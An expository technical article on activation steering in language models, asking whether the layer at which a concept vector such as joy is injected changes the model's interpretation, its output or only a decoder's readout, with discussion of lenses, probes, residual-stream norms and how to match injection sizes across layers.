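# Does the layer at which a concept is injected decide whether it changes a language model's interpretation or its output?

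## What is injected, what is read and what counts as an effect

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its internal state while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher finds a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as joy, and adds it to the numbers that make up that state. The model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the addition can be made at any of them. Researchers have often picked a layer near the middle. How much that choice matters depends a good deal on what counts as an effect. A measurement may detect joy inside the model, the model may interpret its input as joyful, or it may just write joyful words, and one experiment can produce any of these without the others.

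### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that runs to 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the update as a plain sum:

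state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and in the models at issue it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A concept represented at a word in the user's question can therefore reach the model's answer only if attention in a later layer carries it there.

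According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights called the final vocabulary matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. The model's computation happens between these two points. A layer's depth is its position in the stack, given as a layer number or as a percentage of the way through.

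### Making a joy vector and adding it

Suppose someone asks a model how to descale a kettle. The question has no particular mood. To inject joy, a researcher first needs a vector for it, and the usual recipe is a subtraction. Run the model on joyful texts and on comparison texts, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, average each set and take the difference:

j = average state on joyful texts − average state on comparison texts

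Features that the two sets share, such as grammar, length and language, should roughly cancel. The remaining direction represents joy, or at least whatever else differed between the sets.

Some methods of building a concept vector are much more careful than others. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used only one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the state on a prompt of the form "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracts the average over 152 neutral words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe the most thorough method for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the mean across all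 the emotions. They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. The resulting vectors responded when only a number in the prompt changed, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken, which suggests that they track meaning rather than vocabulary.

Injection is then one line of arithmetic. At the chosen layer and token positions, the researcher replaces the state h with

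h′ = h + αj

where α sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The same α can be a nudge at one layer and a shove at another, because the residual stream itself differs in length from layer to layer, so comparing layers takes more care than the formula suggests.

Two other edits are easy to confuse with this one. Patching replaces an activation outright with the activation from another run. The researcher might take the state on the word "kettle" from a run in which the user had just announced an engagement and put it into the run with the neutral question. That imports joy, along with everything else that differed between the two runs. A swap is narrower. It writes the state as a certain amount of joy, a certain amount of a second concept such as sorrow, and a remainder, then exchanges the two amounts:

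h = a·j + b·s + rest becomes h′ = b·j + a·s + rest

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest unchanged. It does nothing if the two amounts are equal, whereas an injection always makes a change. On the kettle question, where there is hardly any joy or sorrow to exchange, a swap would change almost nothing, while an injection would add joy whether or not the text gives any reason for it. Swaps therefore suit tasks in which the model is already using one of the two concepts.

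### Reading a concept back out

A readout is what a decoder recovers from an activation. The simplest decoder is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from the residual stream. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If the concept is joy, for example, a high total means the probe predicts that joy is present.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the state at a middle layer by the final vocabulary matrix, as if the model had stopped there, to get a ranked list of tokens. When Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied their "happy" vector by that matrix, the tokens it raised most included "excited", "excitement" and "exciting". The method assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format the last layer uses, which is a fair approximation late in the model but a poor one early on.

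The Jacobian lens corrects for this. For each layer, it uses a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's state would alter the final-layer state at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then by the vocabulary matrix, gives the words that the activation tends to make the model produce at that position or later. As Barez and colleagues point out, the lens still works one token at a time, so a concept that takes several tokens may show up only as an ambiguous fragment.

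Some language models are trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such describers on about a million examples. The researcher injects an activation at layer 1 of the describer, rescaled to match the length of the state already there, and asks a question about it in English. In one test, the activations came from models built in earlier work, each trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. Barez and colleagues report that describers of this kind have a serious problem, because they may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and guess the answer from that. Injecting a concept into the model being studied avoids part of this problem. If joy is injected while that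 model reads a question about kettles, reconstructing the question would not lead the describer to guess joy.

### Three outcomes

After an injection, a researcher can look for a change in the readout, in interpretation or in behaviour. A change in interpretation means that a later computation uses the concept as an input, so the concept's effect depends on what comes next. A change in behaviour means that the model produces different tokens or assigns tokens different probabilities. The kettle question is enough to distinguish these three effects.

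Suppose we add the joy vector after the last layer, at the word "kettle" in the question. Any reasonable decoder applied at that position will now find joy, but every token of the answer will stay the same. No attention step remains to carry the vector to other positions, and the model's prediction at "kettle" is not used because the next word of the question is already there.

If the same late injection is made at the final position of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer, the vocabulary matrix converts the vector directly into higher scores for words like "exciting". With enough strength, the reply will open with one of these words, and would do so just as readily if the question were about tax law. For that first token, at least, the injection changes the model's behaviour without changing its interpretation. The model then processes "exciting" from the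 bottom layer up like any other word in the text, so the two kinds of change can become harder to separate over a long steered answer.

An injection could also change the model's interpretation without immediately changing its behaviour. For example, a joy vector might be added to the words of the question at some earlier layer, and the model might still give the usual advice about vinegar. Asked afterwards what mood the person was in, it would answer "cheerful", and asked for the opposite of that mood, it would answer "miserable". A vector that only made joyful words more likely could not produce the second answer. *Verbalizable Representations* reports something close to this delayed effect. A "lightning" vector injected into the user's turn made the model write the word only at the point where it was reporting on an implanted thought.

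Sofroniew and colleagues found an effect that depends on context. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, labelled A and B, and turned its choices into Elo scores, as used to rate chess players. Before any steering, "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465 and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. They then injected emotion vectors across the middle layers, on the words describing half of the activities, at half the average length of the residual stream. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Only the model's choice of letter counted as output, and every pair appeared in both orders. The same vector on the same activity therefore had to push the model towards A in one trial and B in the other, which a fixed push towards particular words cannot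 do. Later layers must have combined the injected emotion with the position of the activity. It is harder to say whether the model came to see the activity as blissful or just attached a generic "good" to it.

An injection can also change behaviour without showing up in a readout, because decoders miss some of the concepts a model represents. For example, an injection in the first few layers may alter the answer even though the logit lens returns noise at those layers, so not finding a concept in a readout is weak evidence that it is absent.

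### Why a decodable concept need not be a used one

Some of what a readout shows after an injection is true by construction. If a linear probe for joy scores a state h as w·h, then injecting the joy vector j at strength α changes the score to w·h + α(w·j). The score therefore rises whenever w points even partly along j, whatever the model does next. A readout at the layer of injection shows little more than that the two vectors overlap. A readout several layers later is more informative, though the model may have passed the vector along without using it.

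The same gap exists in unedited models. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target. The obvious check is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the model may have had a second copy of the information.

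Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a removal test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features, and used it to find the features weighted most heavily by a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of 42. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much but flipped only 6% of the answers, against 1% for random features. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, roughly 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers,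 but much less than their effect on the probe's score would suggest.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use an existing term, the "predict/control discrepancy", for this mismatch, in which the features that best predict a behaviour are often not the ones that best steer it. They turned several decoders into editing tools and tested them on four models. For simple concepts, edits through the logit lens and a trained variant of it beat edits along probe directions. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned spurious correlations.

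### Where the middle-layer habit came from

The preference for middle layers began as an intuition backed by trial and error. Researchers supposed that early layers held word-level detail, the last layers held the next word, and the middle layers held meaning. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that a vector added mid-stack could make a model reproduce an entire sentence, and speculated that the middle layers hold rich features while the embedding layer captures only low-level information. Turner and colleagues chose their layer by tuning and reported in 2023 that the middle worked best, as they had expected from past work. But in their own sweep of GPT-2-XL, a wedding vector was already effective at the first layer, peaked at layer 6 of 48 and declined from there. The sweep also measured only behaviour, by counting wedding words in the output,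 so it could not distinguish a model that takes the conversation to be about a wedding from one that has become more likely to write "bride". Despite these results, *Steering Awareness* still relied on earlier work when it injected at about two-thirds depth. By October 2026 the choice of layer had become less fixed, and *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared early, middle and late layers, short runs of neighbouring layers and all layers at once, without favouring any of them in advance.

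## What the architecture predicts, and how to match injections in size

The model's design settles part of the question without an experiment. The later a vector is injected, the fewer layers it passes through before the output, from almost all of them near the bottom of the stack to none after the last layer. Working out the consequences takes a little algebra, as does making injections at two different depths the same size.

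### From the injected vector to the token scores

Each layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models as pre-norm, which means that attention and the MLP each read a normalised copy of the stream (one rescaled to a standard length). The layers never rescale the stream itself, so it can be any length.

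Now add αv to the state at layer ℓ, at one token position. The next layer receives a slightly different input and produces a slightly different output. When α is small, the difference in its output is close to some matrix A times αv, so the total change after that layer is

(I + A)αv

where I is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. One more layer, with matrix B, turns this into

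(I + B)(I + A)αv = (I + A + B + BA)αv

Each of the four terms describes one route for the vector. It can pass both layers untouched, act through either one alone, or act through the first and then the second. Every further layer doubles the number of routes, so an injection with ten layers left has 1,024 routes at its own position, and an injection after the last layer has one. An early injection can therefore feed many later components, and its effect is hard to predict because any of them might reverse it.

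Multiplying these matrices all the way up gives the Jacobian J, which is the quantity that the Jacobian lens averages over many prompts. For a single prompt there is one J for the position of the injection and another for each later position, because attention carries information forwards. The last steps are the final normalisation and the vocabulary matrix W. To first order, the injection therefore changes the token scores at a given position by

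change in scores ≈ α W N J v

where N stands for the effect of the final normalisation. N divides the change by something proportional to the length of the final state. It also removes whatever part of the change points along that state, because making a vector longer has no effect once the model rescales it.

After the last layer, J is the identity at the injected position and zero at every later one, so the formula reduces to α W N v. This raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary by a fixed amount. No layers remain that could combine joy with the rest of the question.

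Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model of this kind, with steered scores W(h + αv). Each token's score changes linearly with α, but its probability does not. A token's probability rises only while the slope of its score is above the average slope, weighted by current probabilities. That average increases with α because tokens with higher slopes gain probability. Most tokens therefore become more likely, peak and then become less likely, while only those with the highest slope keep gaining probability. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. The paper also tested these predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall. A joy vector that makes a reply upbeat at one strength may reduce it to one repeated word at a higher strength.

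An injection that only shifts token scores can still have a substantial effect. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone closed over half the gap between the original model and full training. It did so largely by making the model begin its answer with "To", which influenced the rest of the solution. When the researchers instead put "To" at the end of the prompt and left the model unsteered, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

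The vector for the next-to-last layer worked differently. It acted mainly through the last layer's MLP, and it kept over half its benefit when the researchers inserted it after that layer's attention step. Sinii and colleagues also compared the average shift that each vector caused in the final state. The shifts from all layers except the last were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The last layer's shift had a similarity of only around 0.21 to the others.

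An injection at an earlier position, such as the word "kettle" in the question, can reach the answer only through attention in a later layer. For each later token, attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and takes a weighted mixture of their contents. The injected vector can alter the weights or the contents. The contents seem to matter more, at least for vectors that make a model refuse requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all the attention weights and lost only 8.83% of the steering performance.

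The formula is a linear approximation, and real models depart from it even for fairly small injections. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the state at an early layer, usually layer 2, towards various directions and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. The change stayed very small up to a certain angle, then rose steeply. They call the flat stretch an activation plateau. Directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", generally had more effect than random directions at the same angle. A weak early injection that has no effect therefore does not show that the layer is wrong, because the same vector might work well at twice the strength.

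### When the readout changes and the answer does not

There are several ways a decoder could detect the injected joy without the answer changing, and some depend on the layer more than others.

An injected direction may fail to change the output because the vocabulary matrix hardly responds to it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's vocabulary matrix almost ignores roughly a dozen of the 768 independent directions in the residual stream. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) study the 5% of directions to which the matrix responds least, which is 205 directions in the two models they edited. A probe can read these directions as easily as any others, and the layers before the vocabulary matrix may depend on them heavily. Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B random strings of tokens that repeated halfway through,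 and swapped these 205 components between strings in four neighbouring layers at a time. When the four layers started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, the model almost completely lost its ability to copy the repeated half. A weak response from the vocabulary matrix is therefore a good explanation for an injection that fails at the very end of the model, but not for one that fails in the middle, where later layers can convert the direction into one that does affect the output.

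*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where steering should leave the current prediction unchanged. The researchers prompted models with long strings of letters from a random process that moves between hidden states. To predict well, a model has to track how probable each hidden state is. Some processes have more hidden states than letters, so two different sets of beliefs can imply the same odds for the next letter. The researchers steered the models between such beliefs and could still decode the difference in later layers. Whether the altered belief affects predictions further along the string is unresolved. If it does, a test on the next token alone would have missed a real change of interpretation.

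The layers after the injection may also no longer use the state of the token where the concept was added. Csordás and colleagues replaced a single token's state in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average, at one layer at a time, and checked the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and after that the replacement made very little difference. They got a similar result in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 when they skipped one layer at the earlier tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the later tokens, apart from some special layers at the very top. If this holds for ordinary questions, a probe would detect joy added to "kettle" at 80% depth, but the added joy would barely affect the answer. These experiments used few problems, mostly mathematical ones, so the halfway point may not apply to language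 models in general.

Later layers may also cancel the change. If a layer responds to a change along v by adding λv, the result is (1 + λ)v, so λ = −1 removes the change completely. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during ordinary processing in five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to the one the previous layer had just written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the opposition grew. The next layer almost completely cancelled the change along some directions (λ near −1) and strengthened it along others (λ around 0.5). However, they amplified the model's own contributions, and layers may respond differently to a concept vector from outside the model.

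*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an actual injection and found that its component along the original direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. The paper gives this decay as part of the reason late injections fail to influence the output. That seems backwards, because a late injection has the fewest layers left to weaken it. Decay along the original direction is also ambiguous, because the model may have turned the vector into something else that it still uses. In the experiments by Sinii and colleagues, an early vector improved the model's answers even though the shift it caused soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers.

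A probe fitted separately at each layer gives a better test of cancellation. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) used such probes on diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually cleaning up a noisy draft. The probes estimated how far along the process was. An injection at layer 6 changed that estimate, which then gradually returned almost to normal by the final layers, though extreme values left a lasting trace. Similarly, in most of the models Balcells and colleagues tested, later layers restored the original prediction after steering in roughly the first third of the stack. In these cases the readout and the answer disagree only if the decoder is placed below the layers that undo the injection's effect.

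Finally, the change may reach the output but be too small to alter the top token. Suppose the model's preferred token scores 4 points higher than a rival, and the injection raises the rival's score by 3. The preferred token is still the most likely, but because odds depend exponentially on the difference in scores, its odds against the rival fall from about 55 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the rival's probability rises from 2% to 27%. This is a change in behaviour, but it won't show up in an experiment that records only the most likely answer.

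### A case with three numbers

A final state with three entries, (2, 0, −1), can illustrate this kind of gap. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the first entry is positive and "no" when it is negative. A probe for joy uses only the third entry, so its output is −1, which indicates no joy. Injecting (0, 0, 3) changes the state to (2, 0, 2). The probe's output is now +2, which indicates joy, but the model still answers "yes" because the first entry hasn't changed.

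The example still holds if the state is normalised first, as it is in real models. Dividing each state by its length gives roughly (0.89, 0, −0.45) before the injection and (0.71, 0, 0.71) after it. The probe still flips and the answer is still "yes". If the score for "yes" is the first entry and the score for "no" is its negative, the probability of "yes" falls slightly, from 86% to 80%, because the injection makes the state longer and the first entry becomes a smaller share of it.

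*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes neurons that use this effect in real models. They write long vectors in directions that the vocabulary matrix does not turn into scores. The final normalisation then shrinks every score by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. An older type of normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries. With this type, the first entry in the toy case is 1.67 before the injection and 0.67 after it, still positive. An injection of more than 5 would push it below zero, but only because the toy case has just three entries. In a stream with thousands, a single large entry hardly moves the average.

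At the last layer, the logit lens applies the same normalisation and vocabulary matrix as the model, so its readout after the injection is the same as the model's output, "yes" at 80%. If joyful words rise in that readout, they have also risen in the model's prediction at that position. The Jacobian lens gives the same ranking there, because with no layers left its matrix is only a multiple of the identity, and normalisation removes the multiple. Researchers who claim that a late injection changes the readout but not the answer therefore need to specify which decoder they used. This can happen with a probe at the very last layer, but with a lens it can happen only at a lower layer.

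### The residual stream gets longer with depth

To find out whether depth matters, a researcher has to inject at several layers and keep everything else the same. This is hard because the residual stream has a much larger norm at some layers than at others.

Some growth is unavoidable when layers only ever add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest argument: if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L, or 8 after 64 layers. Actual growth can be far quicker. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports an average length in LLaMA-3.2-1B of 9.26 at the first point measured and 941.86 at the last, a hundredfold increase. When a layer adds f to a state r, the squared length becomes

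|r|² + 2(r·f) + |f|²

The middle term is positive whenever the update points partly along the existing state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this is natural because each layer takes the state as its input. If the updates also grow in proportion to the stream, the stream's length grows exponentially. For example, if each update lengthens the stream by 10%, 48 updates multiply its length by about 97.

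The longer the residual stream, the less a vector of a given length can change its direction, whether the vector comes from one of the model's own layers or is injected. Csordás and colleagues measured the ratio of the length of each layer's contribution to the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few.

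The amount of growth also varies between models. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) had to multiply the stream at one intermediate layer by 10.4 to match the scale of the final layer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit growth, some by shrinking what each layer reads and others by renormalising what it writes. An injection strength that works at layer 20 of one model therefore may not suit layer 20 of another.

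### What to hold equal

If the residual stream has length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, a vector of length 5 injected at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27° at the early layer (the arctangent of 5/10) and about 3° at the late layer (the arctangent of 5/100). If only the early injection works, the reason may be the larger angle rather than the layer's depth.

People still use the same absolute length at every layer, partly because doing so requires no measurements. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), for example, adds one vector at the same strength to every layer except the first two and the last two. That is reasonable if the aim is to give a model a preference for some animal, but it would be a bad way to find out which layer was responsible for the preference.

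The obvious correction is to hold the relative norm constant across layers, meaning the length of the injected vector divided by the length of the stream's state at that layer. At a relative norm of 0.12, the vector has length 1.2 at the early layer and 12 at the late one, and it turns the state by at most about 7° at either layer. It turns the state less if it already points partly in the same direction, and not at all if the two are exactly aligned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this problem by rotating the state through a chosen angle and keeping its length fixed.

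Turning two states by 7° may still be a very different intervention at each layer. For example, a joyful prompt might turn the early state by 2° and the late one by 20°. The natural-scale norm accounts for this by making the injection as long as the change in the model's own activation when the concept changes in the prompt. A difference between average activations already has roughly this length, unless it is rescaled to length 1. In the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, α = 1 moves a state by exactly the distance between the two averages. Balcells and colleagues go further and compute a separate step for each token, from the belief the model should currently hold to the belief they want it to hold. One test of function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a word's opposite, also uses natural scale.

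Natural scale has two weaknesses. First, an average difference tends to be shorter than the typical difference between two individual prompts, because the individual differences point in somewhat different directions and partly cancel. Setting α = 1 may therefore inject less than a real prompt would. Second, at a layer where the model does not yet represent the text as joyful, the natural change will be close to zero or will mostly reflect the particular words used. A natural-scale injection there will probably do nothing. That result would be evidence about how the model normally works, but not about what a stronger injection at that layer could do.

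The last option is to match injections by their effect on the output rather than by the size of the vector. Kuleshova and colleagues needed such a comparison for their copying experiment, since damaging any 205 components might make a model worse at everything. For each group of layers, they measured how much their edit harmed the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text. They then found another set of components, to which the vocabulary matrix responds more strongly, where the same edit did equal harm. In Qwen3-8B, this second edit left copying largely intact, so general damage could not explain the first edit's effect on copying.

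Matching two injections by their effect on output is a good way to find out what *else* they do. If an early and a late injection raise the probability of joyful words equally, a researcher can then ask the model for the opposite of the user's mood and see which injection's effect carries over to that question. But matching on output can't show which layer has more influence on behaviour, because the researcher has already made the influence equal. It would be especially unsuitable for testing whether a late injection can change a probe's reading without changing the answer, because it requires increasing the injection's strength until the answer changes.

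The table applies all four conventions to the two layers above, again with vectors at right angles to the stream. The natural-scale lengths of 2 and 30 are made up for illustration.

| What is held equal | Injected length, early and late | Turn, early and late | What is left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | 5 and 5 | 27° and 3° | The angle, and the share of the state that the vector makes up |
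| Relative norm | 1.2 and 12 | 7° and 7° | Whether a change of this size ever occurs naturally |
| Natural-scale norm | 2 and 30 | 11° and 17° | The angle, and the effect on the output |
| Effect on the output | Whatever is needed | Whatever results | Size, angle and how natural the change is |

A researcher must also choose whether to extract one vector and use it at every layer or extract a new one at each layer. Using a single vector keeps the direction constant, but later layers may represent the concept along a different direction. A vector extracted at layer 10 might then fail at layer 30 only because its direction doesn't match the one layer 30 uses. Findings by Sinii and colleagues suggest that this risk is serious. The shift produced by an early vector was nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own vectors. When they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular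 to the originals, neither performed as well as the original. They trained their vectors to improve reasoning, however, so the problem may be milder for a concept like joy.

Extracting a new vector at each layer avoids the mismatch but changes both the depth and the vector at once. The joy vector from layer 3 may be mostly about vocabulary and the one from layer 30 mostly about mood, so a difference in their effects could come from either change. This is still the better choice for most purposes, because every layer gets a vector that means something there. Reporting how well each vector separates joyful from neutral text at its own layer would help readers tell the two explanations apart.

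### Does the length matter, or only the angle?

Matching injections by relative norm or rotation assumes that direction is what counts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested that assumption on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

The first experiment compared probes given the original activations, the activations rescaled to length 1, or only their lengths. For sentiment in film reviews, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had accuracies of 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% respectively, where guessing would get about 50%. The pattern was the same across the other models and datasets. Almost everything a linear probe can learn about these concepts is in the activation's direction.

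They then steered the models at 75% depth, describing the strength of each edit by the cosine between the edited state and the concept direction. For a state that starts at right angles to the concept, simple addition reaches a cosine of γ when the relative norm is

γ / √(1 − γ²)

A cosine of 0.1 needs a relative norm of about 0.1. The strongest setting tested, 0.7, needs a vector almost as long as the state and leaves the state about 40% longer. At high strengths, a rotation that reached the same cosine but kept the state's original length did much more damage than adding the vector, both to the model's prediction of ordinary text and to its score on a test of general knowledge.

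In their cleanest comparison, Aparin and Gaintseva fixed the cosine at 0.7 and varied only the length. Making the state 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. So the angle largely determines how much of the concept gets in, and the length affects whether the model can still write coherently. They suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length displaces other information the state needs to hold, though they did not test this directly.

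Their measurements also show that relative norm depends on which tokens' lengths go into the denominator. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length of the stream at the last prompt token varied by only about 8% from prompt to prompt (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Across all prompt tokens it varied by 140%, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 479%. The main cause is the first token, where the stream can be far longer than at the rest. If the stream has length 10,000 at the first token of a 100-token prompt and 100 at every other token, the average is 199. An injection at 0.12 of that average has a relative norm of 0.24 at nearly every token, double the stated value. Leaving out the first token, or measuring each token separately, avoids this error. Gemma-2-9B needs the separate measurements in any case, because the length varied by 53% even at its last prompt tokens.

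Matching the angle and reporting the length seems the most sensible default for comparing layers. But all of this steering took place at 75% depth, and equal angles do not guarantee equal effects at different layers. Activation plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the injection and the measurement, so a 7° rotation might disappear at layer 2 and have a clear effect at layer 30. Only by testing a range of strengths at each layer can we distinguish a layer that cannot use the concept from one that needs a stronger injection.

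## When concepts form and settle: evidence from readouts alone

Before injecting a concept, a researcher can record the depth at which it becomes readable in the unedited model. The most detailed study of this kind is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the Jacobian lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found three bands. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts were mostly noise. From about 38% to about 92% depth, they contained words for abstract concepts, often ones that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After that, they mostly contained the next token.

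In one example, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" at a range of layers and words like "fruit" and "imagine" at others. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

### How the researchers drew the boundaries

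Gurnee and colleagues used five main measures. The first compares the lens at different depths. At each layer, the lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream. The researchers used centered kernel alignment to compare the pattern of similarities among these directions between every pair of layers. The layers fell into three blocks: an early one covering about a third of the model, a long middle one and a short late one.

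They also checked how often the top words in the readout included the token the model predicted. This rate was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slowly through the middle band and jumped in the last few layers. They end the middle band at about 92% mainly because of this jump.

A third measure, excess kurtosis, shows how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is zero when the scores follow a bell curve, as random noise would. It stayed near zero for the first third of the model's layers, then rose, and fell near the end.

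Persistence measures how often the top word at one position is still the top word a few positions later, compared with a shuffled baseline. A concept like "orange" can stay relevant for a whole sentence, while a word fragment like "edly" matters at only one position. Persistence was near the baseline in the early layers, highest in the middle band and low again in the final layers.

The last measure is the share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions occupy. In the early layers, the directions for the entire vocabulary occupy only a small part of the space. They spread out sharply at about 38% depth and again near the end, where the lens almost matches the final vocabulary matrix.

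All five measures depend on the same lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is more gradual. The researchers chose the upper boundary partly by judgement because they had no principled way to distinguish a concept in use from a word the model is about to write.

The persistence measure is also biased towards finding persistent concepts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay roughly constant across positions. The lens averages effects over later positions, so if a direction makes "orange" more likely at one position and less likely at another, the two effects cancel. This bias can't fully explain the bands, though, because the same lens finds almost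 no persistence in the first third.

Some concepts form later than the start of the middle band. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout at around 71% depth. The next result, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. For a calculation like this, 50% depth is inside the band but too early to read the first result.

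### Is the first third really empty?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain no readable concepts or the Jacobian lens fails to read them. The lens averages the effect of a change over many prompts. The more layers the change passes through, the more its effect varies between prompts, so much of it cancels out in the average.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this loss in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer open model. With 39 layers between the state and the lens's target, the top word in the readout matched the model's output only 2% of the time, but the lens could still recover "Italy" from a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot.

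The same model showed a similar gap in its early layers. For a question about what the largest land animal eats, Wang and Reid counted how often related words that the model never wrote, such as "mammal", made up a sizeable part of its state. They found none below layer 20 (31% depth) and 42 instances between layers 24 and 48. The zero depended on the cutoff, because their method still picked out the directions for such words in the early layers, but with weights too small to count. The words may therefore have been faintly present in those layers.

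They also found that the distance between a lens and its target can create a false trend. Huginn, which they also tested, passes its state through the same four layers 16 times. When they aimed lenses at only four of those passes, the number of concepts seemed to grow with depth. When they placed a target at the end of every pass, the number was nearly flat through the middle of the model.

*R-Lens* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the blank readouts at early layers are partly a fault of the lens. The R-lens simplifies the derivatives behind the Jacobian lens, for example by treating the scale used in normalisation as fixed, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. In a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" by layer 2 with the R-lens and by layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball"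 appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens never ranked it in the top thousand.

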